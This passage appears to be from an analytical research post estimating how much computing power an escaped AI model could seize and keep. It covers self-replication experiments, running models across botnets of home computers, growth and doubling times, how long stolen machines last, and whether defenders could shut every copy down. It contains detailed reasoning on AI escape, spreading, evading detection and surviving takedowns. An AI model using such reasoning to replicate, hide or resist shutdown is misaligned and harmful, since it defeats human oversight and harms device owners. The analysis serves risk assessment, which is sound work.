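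Small models did much better with notes from earlier attempts. They often got stuck repeating a failed approach, so the researchers periodically replaced the model with a fresh instance that inherited its code and a short record of what had and hadn't worked. Over six generations, this raised the success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84% without changing the weights. Letting the small model request help from a stronger one did very little, because the small model often failed to identify what help it needed.

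The test of the full cycle used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices on a network with no internet access. The researchers placed an AI worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. 差评 counts 39 successful installations out of 40. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B failed. Zhou and Freeman conclude that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

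This seems to conflict with the Palisade experiment, in which Qwen3.6-27B, a model below that limit, copied itself from machine to machine. Differences between the tests could explain the conflict. Qwen3.6-27B is newer than Qwen3.5-9B and uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, while Gemma4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion. The Palisade targets also had large accelerators. Some models under 30 billion parameters can therefore replicate when suitable hardware is available, but no one has shown one spreading across household devices.

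Even a capable small model would spread slowly. Based on the speed of the real TV boxes and the amount of work the installation took, the researchers estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours for each new installation. Failed attempts and lost devices would add to that, which fits their estimate of a doubling time of days. A model that needs 15 boxes would also have to take over and connect 15 more before it could run a second copy.

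### Objections to the study

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were prompted to spread, and that the target devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and from the technology site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

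The complaint about instructions matters for whether a model would start to replicate, but it has little bearing on how much computing power the model could obtain. A model that had already copied itself out of its developer's datacenter would not need a prompt to look for more hardware.

The missing login is a stronger objection, because breaking into a device is often the hardest stage and the test all but removed it. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call their success rate an upper bound. Kimwolf shows that millions of TV boxes are badly protected, which makes the test conditions plausible, but also that human criminals have already found many of those boxes.

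For an estimate of computing power, the test's most important limitation is that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2. It directed the spread from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1-8B, a much weaker model from 2024, on the devices. The test therefore left eight devices with a model that almost certainly could not have continued the spread. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off, but the system that succeeded in their test did have one, the server running GLM-5.2. Saxton quotes them as acknowledging, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

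They also expect the spread to leave traces. TV boxes and ovens rarely download several gigabytes of data, and a model split across devices constantly sends data between them, so internet providers could look for both patterns. This would work less well for gaming computers, whose owners download games many times the size of a small model's weights.

### Smaller models reaching the same level

The warning that small replicators may be months away is based on developers' continuing progress in fitting more ability into a given number of parameters. They do this by choosing better training data, training small models on larger models' answers, and giving small models more practice on tasks with checkable results. A level of ability that needs a server one year may therefore fit on a gaming card a year or two later.

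Zhou and Freeman measured the trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI originally set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Zhou and Freeman found that small models had gained 13.7 points a year. They forecast that, at this rate, a model small enough for TV boxes would match GLM-5.2's score by the end of 2026. They published in mid-October, so the forecast implies that small models were then about three points behind.

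Closing the small gap of three points might not be enough. The index averages many tests, most of them much shorter than a replication attempt, and the small models struggled to join steps together over a long task. Developers also have a reason to train small models towards popular benchmarks, which can raise their scores faster than their general ability. Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate, and say only that replicators may be possible "soon after" it. 爱范儿 takes the forecast to mean within a year or two, which seems a safer interpretation of this evidence.

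The trend seems solid, though the date is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag still held in December 2026, a gaming computer could run a model with benchmark scores close to those of the leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in the Palisade experiment. The failures in October suggest that small models are further behind on long tasks. Still, each year of progress makes the 3,000 large cards among a million home computers more useful, even if nobody compromises another device.

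The same progress helps banks, security companies and rival criminals, who can also run the best small models, and most of them can pay for larger ones. A small model that could have made a lot of money in 2024 would have fewer easy opportunities in late 2026, when its competitors and intended victims use better models.

### A copy or a helper

A small model that spreads through people's homes would usually be a different and weaker model than the one that escaped. Nolan writes that some frontier models may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as Gemma4-26B-A4B. Quantization would not make a model that large fit on a 24 GB card, because even at one bit per parameter, 5 trillion parameters take up 625 GB, about 26 times the card's memory. The escaped model would instead have to download a smaller model or train one on its own answers.

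Something like this happened in both the Palisade and the Anthropic experiments, where Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 all installed models weaker than themselves. In each case the stronger model did the difficult work on hardware it already had, and the number of machines running it stayed the same.

Helpers could still do simple work for money, stay on unmonitored devices, or search for machines with accelerators for an escaped model. They could also carry written instructions, and the gains from inherited notes suggest that these would help with tasks a small model can almost do by itself. But notes didn't enable the small models to complete the full cycle, and a small model that can't tell when it needs advice would manage a long plan badly. If the server running the frontier model went down, the helpers would have only their own abilities and the frontier model's notes.

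If the model that began to spread were instead a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model that someone had trained or modified, every gaming computer it reached could run an exact copy. All 3,750 copies in the estimate would then be as capable as the original, though the original would be much less capable than frontier models.

A million home computers might run 3,750 copies of a small helper model but no copies of an escaped frontier model, so the two should be counted separately. To run on such devices, the escaped model would have to be split among many of them. If each TV box held as much data as in the Anthropic experiment, a single instance of the very large reference model, at 5 TB, would need nearly 6,000 boxes.

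## Running a large model across scattered machines

The large reference model's weights take up about 500 GB at 4 bits each, and a high-end gaming card holds about 5% of that. Running the model on such cards requires splitting the weights across machines, which then exchange intermediate results for every token. The 15 TV boxes worked this way, but they were so slow that the network hardly affected their speed. With fast graphics cards in different homes, the network becomes the main limit on speed.

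### Two ways to split a model

The first way, tensor parallelism, divides every layer among all the machines. A single copy runs faster because the machines work at once, but they have to exchange and combine their results at every layer before any of them can start the next. GLM-5.2 has 78 layers, so if each exchange took 40 milliseconds (ms), one exchange per layer would add more than three seconds to every token, even with only two machines.

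The second way, pipeline parallelism, gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. Each machine sends its result to the next, and the last one produces the token and sends it back to the first. Two machines need only two hand-overs per token, which take 80 ms at the same delay. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), a technical post from a company that builds decentralized AI systems, concludes that this is the only workable way to run very large models over public networks.

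Tensor parallelism loses output when links are slower, even if the chips are close together. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) found that a server's chips lost between 23.5% and 67.4% of their output when ordinary network-class links replaced the fast ones. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts home connections at 20 to 500 megabits per second, which is 500 to 2,000 times slower than typical links inside a cluster.

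### Time per token

In a pipeline, a copy's next token can't start until the previous one has come out of the last machine. Hence

time per token = sum of the machines' computing times + number of hand-overs × delay per hand-over

Adding machines doesn't reduce the first term, because only one of them works on a given copy at any moment. It increases the second.

Suppose that 25 home computers each have a 24 GB gaming card with 20 GB available for weights, which together is just enough to hold the large model. Each token requires reading 16 GB of active weights. At 1,000 GB per second and the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI estimated for datacenter systems, plus 5 ms of fixed delays, computing each token takes about 58 ms. With 40 ms per hand-over between computers, the network adds 25 × 40 = 1,000 ms. The copy produces 0.95 tokens per second, compared with 32 for each of 128 copies on a B200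 server. A sequential job of 1.8 million tokens would take 22 days instead of 16 hours.

Faster graphics cards would hardly help, but shorter distances or fewer machines would. The table gives the speed of one copy for other delays, and for six machines with workstation cards that hold about 83 GB of weights each. It assumes the same computing time in every case.

| Delay per hand-over | 25 machines: tokens per second | 6 machines: tokens per second |
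|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 40 ms | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| 100 ms | 0.39 | 1.5 |

A delay of 10 ms is realistic between datacenters in the same part of the world, and Prime Intellect uses 100 ms for connections between continents. The middle figure is about the longest delay that builders of these systems accept. *mesh llm*, a free program for pooling computers, bars a machine from sharing a model if a message to it takes more than 80 ms round trip, or about 40 ms each way. A botnet with members all over the world would have to group them by region to keep delays that short.

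### Many copies in flight

While one machine works on a copy, the other 24 can work on other copies. Using them this way raises the pipeline's total output, although no single copy runs faster.

Memory limits how many copies can run at once. If each card has 2 GB left for contexts, the 25 cards have 50 GB in total, enough for about 190 copies with 8,500 tokens of context each, or 25 copies with 64,000. The 190 copies would use more of the model's experts than one copy does, and reading the extra ones would add about 0.2 seconds per round. Each copy would then produce about 0.8 tokens per second, for a total of about 150. One server with eight H200s produces 924 tokens per second from 32 copies.

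Adding machines would raise total output. Prime Intellect argues that a longer pipeline usually doesn't do this over the internet, because the delay grows as fast as the number of copies. In this case, though, the weights nearly fill the first 25 cards, so another 25 would mostly add memory for context. By the same arithmetic, 50 machines could serve about 2,260 short-context copies and produce around 740 tokens per second in total, close to the H200 server's output. Each copy would run at about a third of a token per second.

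The connections then also limit output, because every token of every copy has to cross every link. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, each hand-over carried about 13 KB per copy, so one home with a 20-megabit connection would hold the whole pipeline to about 190 tokens per second. Compression helps, as does splitting the copies into groups so that machines compute for one group while another group's data is in transit. Together these raised output by 76% on 20-megabit links, to 67 tokens per second for 32 copies, or only about two per copy.

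A botnet of a million ordinary home computers would have about 750 suitable graphics cards running at any time, enough for 30 instances of the large model. Together, these instances could run about 5,700 short-context copies and produce about 4,500 tokens per second, slightly more than one B200 server.

### Measurements over the internet

Petals was the first well-known system to do this with very large models. A user's computer finds a chain of volunteers' machines that together hold all the model's layers, then sends its text through them (*Petals*, 2022). In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, at 0.83 tokens per second on 14 servers across Europe and North America. The model and the graphics cards are now old, but network delays haven't changed much.

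Their controlled tests offer a check on the formula. With three servers and a user's computer, each token needs four hand-overs, so raising the round-trip delay from almost nothing to 100 ms should add 4 × 50 = 200 ms per token. It added 200 ms in one test and 211 ms in another. With 12 smaller virtual servers, the formula predicts an extra 650 ms, but the measured increase was about 950 ms. If long chains generally exceed the prediction by the same proportion, the 25 home computers would need about 1.5 seconds per token instead of one. Reducing the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second made almost no difference to the speed of a single copy.

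Chen and colleagues tested a newer system, BloomBee, on a 30-billion-parameter model split among three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. It ran 32 copies at a total of 108 tokens per second, or 3.4 per copy, compared with a total of 89 for Petals on the same machines. If compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model of this size would fit on one gaming card, and a single copy could run there at more than 20 tokens per second. Splitting a model that fits on one machine is therefore a mistake, and *mesh llm* splits models only when necessary.

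*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same principle by using as few machines per copy of the weights as possible and keeping each pipeline within one region. It served a 32-billion-parameter model on seven gaming cards in separate datacenters, 10 ms apart, and completed up to 0.43 requests per second. The paper doesn't report tokens per second, so the result can't be compared directly with the others.

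The fastest results come from leyten's open-source project *Shard*, which in June 2026 ran the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on six workstation cards spread across the United States, with a seventh machine coordinating them. Plain generation ran at 1.87 tokens per second, roughly as expected from the formula, but a more elaborate method reached about 30.

| System and year | Model size, parameters | Machines holding layers | Drafting | Tokens per second, each copy |
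|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | 176 billion | 14 | No | 0.83 |
| BloomBee, 2026 | 30 billion | 3 | No | 3.4 |
| Shard, 2026 | 744 billion | 6 | No | 1.87 |
| Shard, 2026 | 744 billion | 6 | Yes | about 30 |
| Shard, 2026 | 120 billion | 3 | Yes | about 40 |

### How far drafting helps

Shard's speed comes from speculative decoding. In a datacenter, drafting mainly saves memory reads, but across scattered machines it also saves trips around the pipeline, which cost far more. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give the time for a group of accepted tokens as

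time for k tokens = k × computing time + one round of network delays

If four drafted tokens pass each check, the 25 home computers would produce 3.2 tokens per second instead of 0.95. Four is reasonable because Song and colleagues got three to four on most tasks, with a speedup of up to 2.6 times. But they used 8-billion-parameter models and fast datacenter links, so their test is better evidence of how many drafted tokens pass than of how fast the method would run over the internet.

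Drafting in this way still leaves most of the pipeline idle. *SpecPipe* (2025) notes that with a single task, only one machine works at a time, even when it is checking several tokens. Sending new guesses into the pipeline before earlier ones have been checked keeps more of the machines busy. *Speculative Pipeline Decoding* (2026) explains that each token then takes roughly as long as one stage, provided the pipeline stays full.

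During Shard's development, drafting alone raised the speed only from 1.87 to 1.99 tokens per second. Sending results straight from the last machine to the coordinator, instead of back along the chain, raised it to 2.94. Keeping many checks in progress at once raised it to 16.6, and a faster draft model raised it to about 30. In the test with the 120-billion-parameter model, moving the coordinator closer to the other machines cut the delay around the ring from 174 to 102 ms and raised the speed by about 40%.

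A wrong guess makes everything behind it in the pipeline useless, so the method works less well with a long chain. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the expected number of tokens from one check as

tokens per check = (1 − a^(L+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

where L is the number of drafted tokens and a is the chance that the large model accepts each one. However many tokens the draft model proposes, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a), which is 5 tokens at 80% acceptance, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. After each mistake the pipeline has to start again, which takes more than a second with 25 home computers. Even with a draft model as fast as Shard's, they would reach at most about 4, 8 or 15 tokens per second at those three rates. The acceptance rates in Song and colleagues' tests point to the lower end.

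Drafting also uses machine time and bandwidth that other copies need. Chen and colleagues found that with 32 copies, drafting raised output by 12.5% on a datacenter network and by 1% at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, it reduced output from 95 tokens per second to 75, because sending the extra guesses took more time than they saved. A scattered pipeline can therefore run one copy fairly fast or many copies slowly, while a server can run many copies at a useful speed.

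Based on Shard, six or seven large cards rented singly from different marketplace sellers could run one copy of the large model at a useful speed, without the linked server it would otherwise need. A group of ordinary gaming computers would be much slower, mainly because it needs four times as many hand-overs.

### When a machine drops out

If any machine in the pipeline disappears, every copy running on that pipeline stops, because no other machine in it has the missing layers. The context memory for those layers is lost too. Tensor parallelism has the same weakness, even in a datacenter. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) notes that one failed device can stall a request and force the other devices to repeat work.

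Home computers would drop out often. If each stays available for six hours at a stretch, a group of 25 loses one about every 14 minutes. A copy running without drafting writes around 800 tokens in that time. Sending 20 GB of weights to a replacement over a 100-megabit connection takes 27 minutes, so the group would fall steadily behind unless it had spare machines with the right layers already loaded.

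Petals handles this by having the user's computer keep everything it has sent to each stage. When a server fails, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the stored data, and the new server rebuilds only the missing context memory. Borzunov and colleagues compared this with starting again from scratch, using a 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs and simulated failures:

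| Chance that a hand-over fails | Starting again: tokens per second | Petals' recovery: tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | Did not finish in an hour | 2.17 |

Losing one machine every 14 minutes from a group of 25 is equivalent to about one failure in 20,000 hand-overs, a rate that appears to do little harm in this table's test of only 1,024 tokens. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context would have about 1.3 GB of stored data for each stage, which would take nearly two minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Sending the data for 25 such copies would take over 40 minutes, and by then two or three more machines would have dropped out.

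Copying the context memory to a second machine as the text grows would be more efficient. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describes a datacenter system that does this in the background, so that requests can continue almost immediately after a failure. For a model with compressed context memory like Kimi K2.6's, each of the 25 machines would have to send only about 1.2 KB per token. But each machine would need a spare with the same part of the model already loaded, and the system would need twice the context memory. Each instance would therefore need about 50 home computers, and a botnet could run half as many instances.

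Systems for scattered machines don't yet go that far. In *Parallax*, the remaining GPUs take over missing layers by reloading weights. *mesh llm* can take about a minute to detect that a model has lost its last server. *Shard*, the fastest of them, lists fault tolerance as future work.

Both problems get worse as the model gets larger. The very large reference model would need 250 home computers. Without drafting, network delays alone would take 10 seconds per token, and a machine would drop out about every minute and a half. A job of 1.8 million tokens would take more than 200 days, even if each lost machine were replaced instantly.

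## How long capacity could be held and how fast it could grow

Machines in a scattered pipeline may drop out for only a few hours, but owners and cloud providers also take machines back permanently. An escaped model would have to keep replacing lost machines to maintain its capacity, and add them faster than it lost them to grow.

### Gains and losses

If the model gains machines at a steady rate, the number it holds settles at

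machines held = machines gained per day × average holding time

Suppose the AI takes over 20 servers a day and keeps each one for three days. Its total reaches 60 on the third day and stays there, because it then loses 20 servers a day as it gains 20 more. If these were all B200 servers with eight accelerators, they could run 7,680 copies of the large reference model at about 32 tokens per second each. Taking over two servers a day and keeping each for 30 days would also lead to a total of 60, with a tenth as many takeovers each day.

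In practice, the AI would lose servers in groups, because a provider that closes an account takes back every server on it at once. The copies running on those servers would lose any work they hadn't saved elsewhere.

The total can also grow exponentially, because each machine can help obtain more. Whether it does depends on how many new machines each one yields before the model loses it:

new machines per machine = holding time ÷ time to obtain each new machine

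Epidemiologists use the same quantity, the reproduction number, to measure how many people each patient infects. A population grows exponentially if the number is above one and eventually dies out if it is below one, however large it was at the start. Anthropic describes the same condition for a botnet of household devices. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the network could continue growing if compromised devices infected enough additional machines.

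Growth slows as suitable hosts run out, because more and more attempts reach machines that the model already holds. In the simplest version of this calculation, the population levels off at

machines held = suitable hosts × (1 − 1 ÷ new machines per machine)

where the last number is the one that applied at the start, when hosts were plentiful. The rough estimate for exposed Ray servers was 230 accelerators that a thief could take. If each yields three more at first, the population levels off at about 150, enough for 1,500 copies of the small model. If each yields ten, it levels off at about 210. Spreading more than three times as fast adds only a third to the final number, so the supply of hosts matters more.

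Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and similar devices, followed this pattern in 2016. According to a 2017 study by Antonakakis and colleagues, it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then settled at 200,000 to 300,000. It later peaked at about 600,000, once new versions could infect more kinds of device.

A model that rents its servers can grow by spending its profit on renting more. If its copies earn 20% more than their rent each month and it spends all the profit this way, the fleet grows by 20% a month and doubles in just under four months. That growth ends when the model runs out of customers at that price or servers to rent.

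### Doubling times from the experiments

The three hops in the Palisade chain took about 54 minutes each. Each copy attacked only one further machine, so a longer chain at the same pace would add about 27 machines a day. But earlier copies could keep attacking too, and if every copy took over one new machine every 54 minutes, the number of machines would double in that time.

Capacity on household devices would grow much more slowly, taking days to double. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of 28 to 51 hours per installation was for Qwen3.5-9B. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) gives a figure of 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. The table uses the slower end of each range and assumes that the model starts with one machine, loses none and never runs out of hosts.

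| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Time to 1,000 machines | Time to one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, every attempt succeeds | 54 minutes | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| Palisade, one attempt in three succeeds | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 2.2 days |
| Household devices, Qwen3.5-9B | 51 hours | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Household devices, Gemma4-26B-A4B | 150 hours | 9 weeks | 18 weeks |

The second row uses the success rate from Palisade's larger set of trials for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that completed the chain. At the first row's pace, the model would reach 120 million machines in a day, but only millions of accelerators of the kind it needs have shipped. The Decoder mentions a public simulator of a worst-case spread, but nobody has measured the actual rates on the open internet.

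The 54 minutes don't include the search for a target, which Air and colleagues didn't test. In the rough estimate for Ray, only about one exposed server in a thousand would both have a large accelerator and be successfully hacked. If a copy took ten minutes to check each server (a guess), one copy would need a week to find a suitable one, and ten copies sharing an accelerator would need 17 hours. The doubling time would then be about 18 hours instead of 54 minutes, and the model would take all of those 230 accelerators in about a week.

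The figures for household devices also cover only the work of getting a model to run on a device. They omit most of the obstacles, including finding the device and breaking into it. However, faster devices or better software could shorten the installation time considerably.

Even with a doubling time of 150 hours, a botnet could grow from one device to a million in about four months, depending on how quickly people removed the infections and how many devices the AI could break into. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AIs could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet in 6 to 12 months (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). But a botnet of a million devices could do a lot of damage to networks while providing little computing power, since a million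 TV boxes match only about 20 H100s.

### How long stolen machines last

No large cloud company seems to publish how long it usually takes to suspend an abused account, and individual cases range from minutes to years. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks exposed Amazon cloud credentials on GitHub to study thieves who looked for them there. Amazon restricted the credentials within two minutes. Yet the same thieves had been active for at least two years, presumably using credentials that Amazon hadn't spotted. In the Ukrainian case with a million virtual computers, the provider reported the activity to Europol at least a year after it began.

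Such cases mostly show how long a criminal kept operating, which can be far longer than they held any one machine. A thief who spent seven years mining on 5,000 hosting accounts may have lost most of them within weeks. To apply the steady-state rule, we need to know how long each machine is held. For servers, the nearest available figure is the median time to detect an intrusion, which was 10 days according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, cited by Air and colleagues.

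Air and colleagues compare those 10 days with the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication took, and conclude that copies could appear faster than people could find and remove them. That is plausible for the first few hours in a network with many suitable servers. But Mandiant's median includes many intruders who try to stay quiet, while a model running at full load uses expensive accelerators that the owner needs for other work. I expect an intruder to keep busy accelerators for less than 10 days on average, and idle or forgotten ones for much longer. The holding time also includes however long the owner takes to act after detecting the intruder.

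Models had trouble keeping access to machines in UK AISI's 2025 tests. This matters because doubling the holding time increases the steady-state total as much as doubling the number of takeovers.

Records for home devices allow a better estimate. If infections disappear at a constant rate, the 14-day clean-up shares for infected customers (92% when internet providers stepped in, 74% without notification) imply average holding times of 5.5 and 10.4 days. Dividing them by the installation times gives the number of new devices that each device could yield:

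| Time to prepare each new device | Held for 10.4 days | Held for 5.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours (Qwen3.5-9B, fast) | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 51 hours (Qwen3.5-9B, slow) | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 71 hours (Gemma4-26B-A4B, fast) | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 150 hours (Gemma4-26B-A4B, slow) | 1.7 | 0.9 |

In the slowest case, when internet providers step in, each copy would make fewer than one attempt on average before losing its device, so the population would shrink. In the other cases, it could grow only if enough attempts succeeded. At 51 hours per attempt and a holding time of 5.5 days, at least 39% would have to succeed. A model on household devices might therefore be vulnerable to ordinary clean-up work. However, a model saved to a device's storage might last longer than simple malware, which often disappears when the owner restarts the device.

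### What takedowns removed

Police and technology companies have broken up several botnets of more than half a million computers. Their announcements, and later sightings by security researchers, give this record:

| Botnet | Active since | Action against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | 2011 | June 2014: authorities took control of a network of 500,000 to one million computers | A new version appeared within weeks but stayed much smaller |
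| TrickBot | 2016 | October 2020: Microsoft and partners disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified | It kept operating until 2022 |
| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021: police from eight countries seized the servers behind 1.6 million infections | It returned after ten months |
| 911 S5 | 2014 | May 2024: a US-led operation seized its servers and arrested the alleged operator | It had already closed once, in 2022, and returned under a new name in 2023 |
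| Qakbot | 2008 | August 2023: the FBI took over a network of more than 700,000 computers and sent them a removal program | New attacks began in December 2023, on a small scale |

These botnets lasted three to fifteen years before the main action against them. The takedowns removed a lot of capacity at once, but in most cases someone soon started again. The criminals behind the Ray campaign recovered even faster, within five days.

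An escaped model could be harder to remove than a botnet in one respect, because a machine with its own weights and agent software can keep running without outside instructions. Most botnet takedowns seized the servers that controlled the infected computers, and the FBI used Qakbot's own control system to deliver its removal program. Air and colleagues therefore argue that defenders would have to disable every copy of an escaped model.

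Computers can stay infected for years. Defenders cut Conficker, a worm from 2008, off from its creators in 2009, but Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected. Conficker used so few resources that owners had little reason to notice it, whereas a model that kept a graphics card running at full power would be much more noticeable.

### Time lost in copying the weights

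A new machine is of no use to the model until the weights arrive. The time this takes is

transfer time = size of the weights in bits ÷ connection speed

The large model's 500 GB (4,000 gigabits) take 67 minutes to send at one gigabit per second and 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the model holds each server for three days, the faster transfer takes up 1.5% of that time and the slower one 15%. On average, 59 of the example's 60 servers would be running the model with the faster transfer, and 51 with the slower one. If the owner took a server back after three hours, the faster transfer would take more than a third of that time and the slower one would not finish.

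The sender's connection also limits growth. Supplying 20 new servers a day from one place means sending 10 TB, which would take 22 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. To grow faster, the model would need more bandwidth or would have to use new machines to pass the weights on, as the copies in the Palisade chain did. An open-weight model could download its weights from a public site instead.

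Transferring the weights accounts for little of the delay with a small model. Even at 16 bits, the 54 GB of weights for Qwen3.6-27B take only about seven minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, so breaking in and installing software would take up most of a 54-minute hop. The same hop would take nearly two hours with the large model's weights.

Transfers also fail. The larger open-weight model Palisade tested, Qwen3.5-122B, has about 119 GB of weights. Across the three hops of the separate test in isolated environments, it located the weights file in 85 runs but copied it to the new machine in only 47. Air and colleagues attribute most failures from this stage onward to transfers timing out and the agent running out of context. Better agent software could probably fix many of them.

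### Could anyone shut them all down?

In the forum debate about blocking purchases, the researcher who doubted that anyone could shut down every rogue AI imagined the copies split into dozens or hundreds of small groups. Each group could run its own operation, so discovering one wouldn't expose the rest. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and criminal hacker networks that had far less labor available than the AI copies would.

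Suppose there are 300 such groups and investigators have a 10% chance of finding each one every month. If no group starts another, about 85 remain after a year, and the last one survives for about five years on average. If each group starts another roughly every nine or ten months, the total never falls. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why removing most of a population can take much less time than removing all of it.

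Storing the large model's weights for a later restart is also cheap. It costs about $10 a month at ordinary cloud prices, less than ten minutes' rent for a B200 server, though a surviving copy or a human accomplice would have to restart the model. Patching a single vulnerability might not stop the spread either. According to CleverHans, the site of the research group behind the adaptive worm, such a patch stops a traditional worm, but an AI worm can look for a different way in.

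The opposing argument is that running a large model leaves records, even if storing a file on a disk leaves almost none. The 60 B200 servers in the example would cost $3.3 million a month at market rents. If the AI used stolen accounts, the account holders would be billed more than $300,000 every three days. If it owned 60 servers with eight H100s each, they would draw about 600 kilowatts, as much as nearly 500 American homes. A single server in an office draws too little power to stand out, so power use is more likely to reveal large sites than scattered machines.

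Suitable hosts are also much scarcer than ordinary computers. To deal with the large model, defenders would only have to examine devices with enough fast memory to run it. Most of these belong to companies with good reason to know how their accelerators are being used. Tighter control over new chips would matter more each year as the AI's old hardware failed and became outdated.

The researchers also disagree about what governments could do. One argued that a rogue AI could keep up with the labs only if governments slowed AI development sharply, and that governments able to agree on this could also agree to restrict rogue AIs' access to hardware. Another replied that cutting off every rogue AI might be considerably harder than slowing down a few companies, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

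I think the argument that governments couldn't achieve a complete shutdown is strong for the small model and fairly weak for the very large one. Governments can shrink either population without finding every copy, as long as each machine leads to fewer than one new machine on average. But a single gaming computer that investigators missed could run the small model and restart the spread. The very large model needs nine H100 servers to run, so if only eight were left, a person or a smaller model would have to help it obtain the ninth.

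## Speed and number of copies compared with deployment inside a lab

A model running inside a leading lab has access to millions of H100-equivalents. Sixty stolen B200 servers, the example used for holding times, are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. This difference greatly limits how many copies can run but has much less effect on how fast each one works.

### Accelerators in the labs and in the world

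Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware, owned or rented, each leading developer used at the end of 2025. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic.

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its datacenters drew 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports a similar figure, 1.64 million, calculated separately from OpenAI's cloud bills. Anthropic's figure comes from a less neutral source. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo telling investors how far ahead OpenAI was. Google's figure depends on a guess that DeepMind uses about half of its parent company's AI hardware.

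Labs also need accelerators for research and training. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between that work and inference in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Google doesn't publish a split. Epoch AI finds weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research, which would leave 580,000 for inference.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because new chips take months to install, probably only 12 to 16 million were running. The five best-equipped labs together used less than half of them.

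These numbers were out of date by December 2026. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to finish the year with 5 to 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI takes this to mean about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. That would be about 7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and just under 5 million for Anthropic.

Anthropic's spending supports this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, a typical price for a long contract in 2025, that would pay for about 3 million H100-equivalents. If that number grew fourfold a year, it would reach about 5 million by the end of December, or somewhat less if Anthropic paid the higher rents of 2026. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about 40 million H100-equivalents may now be running worldwide.

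Announcements can suggest much larger fleets. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, but that figure includes capacity for later years.

### Copies a lab could run

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic, which makes a GB200 equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If the same ratio holds for the closely related B200, a server with eight B200s equals 20 H100-equivalents. That server runs 128 copies of the large reference model at 32 tokens per second, or 6.4 copies per H100-equivalent.

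An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 32 copies on a server with eight H200s is only four per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI notes that the unit suits training better than other uses because it ignores differences in memory.

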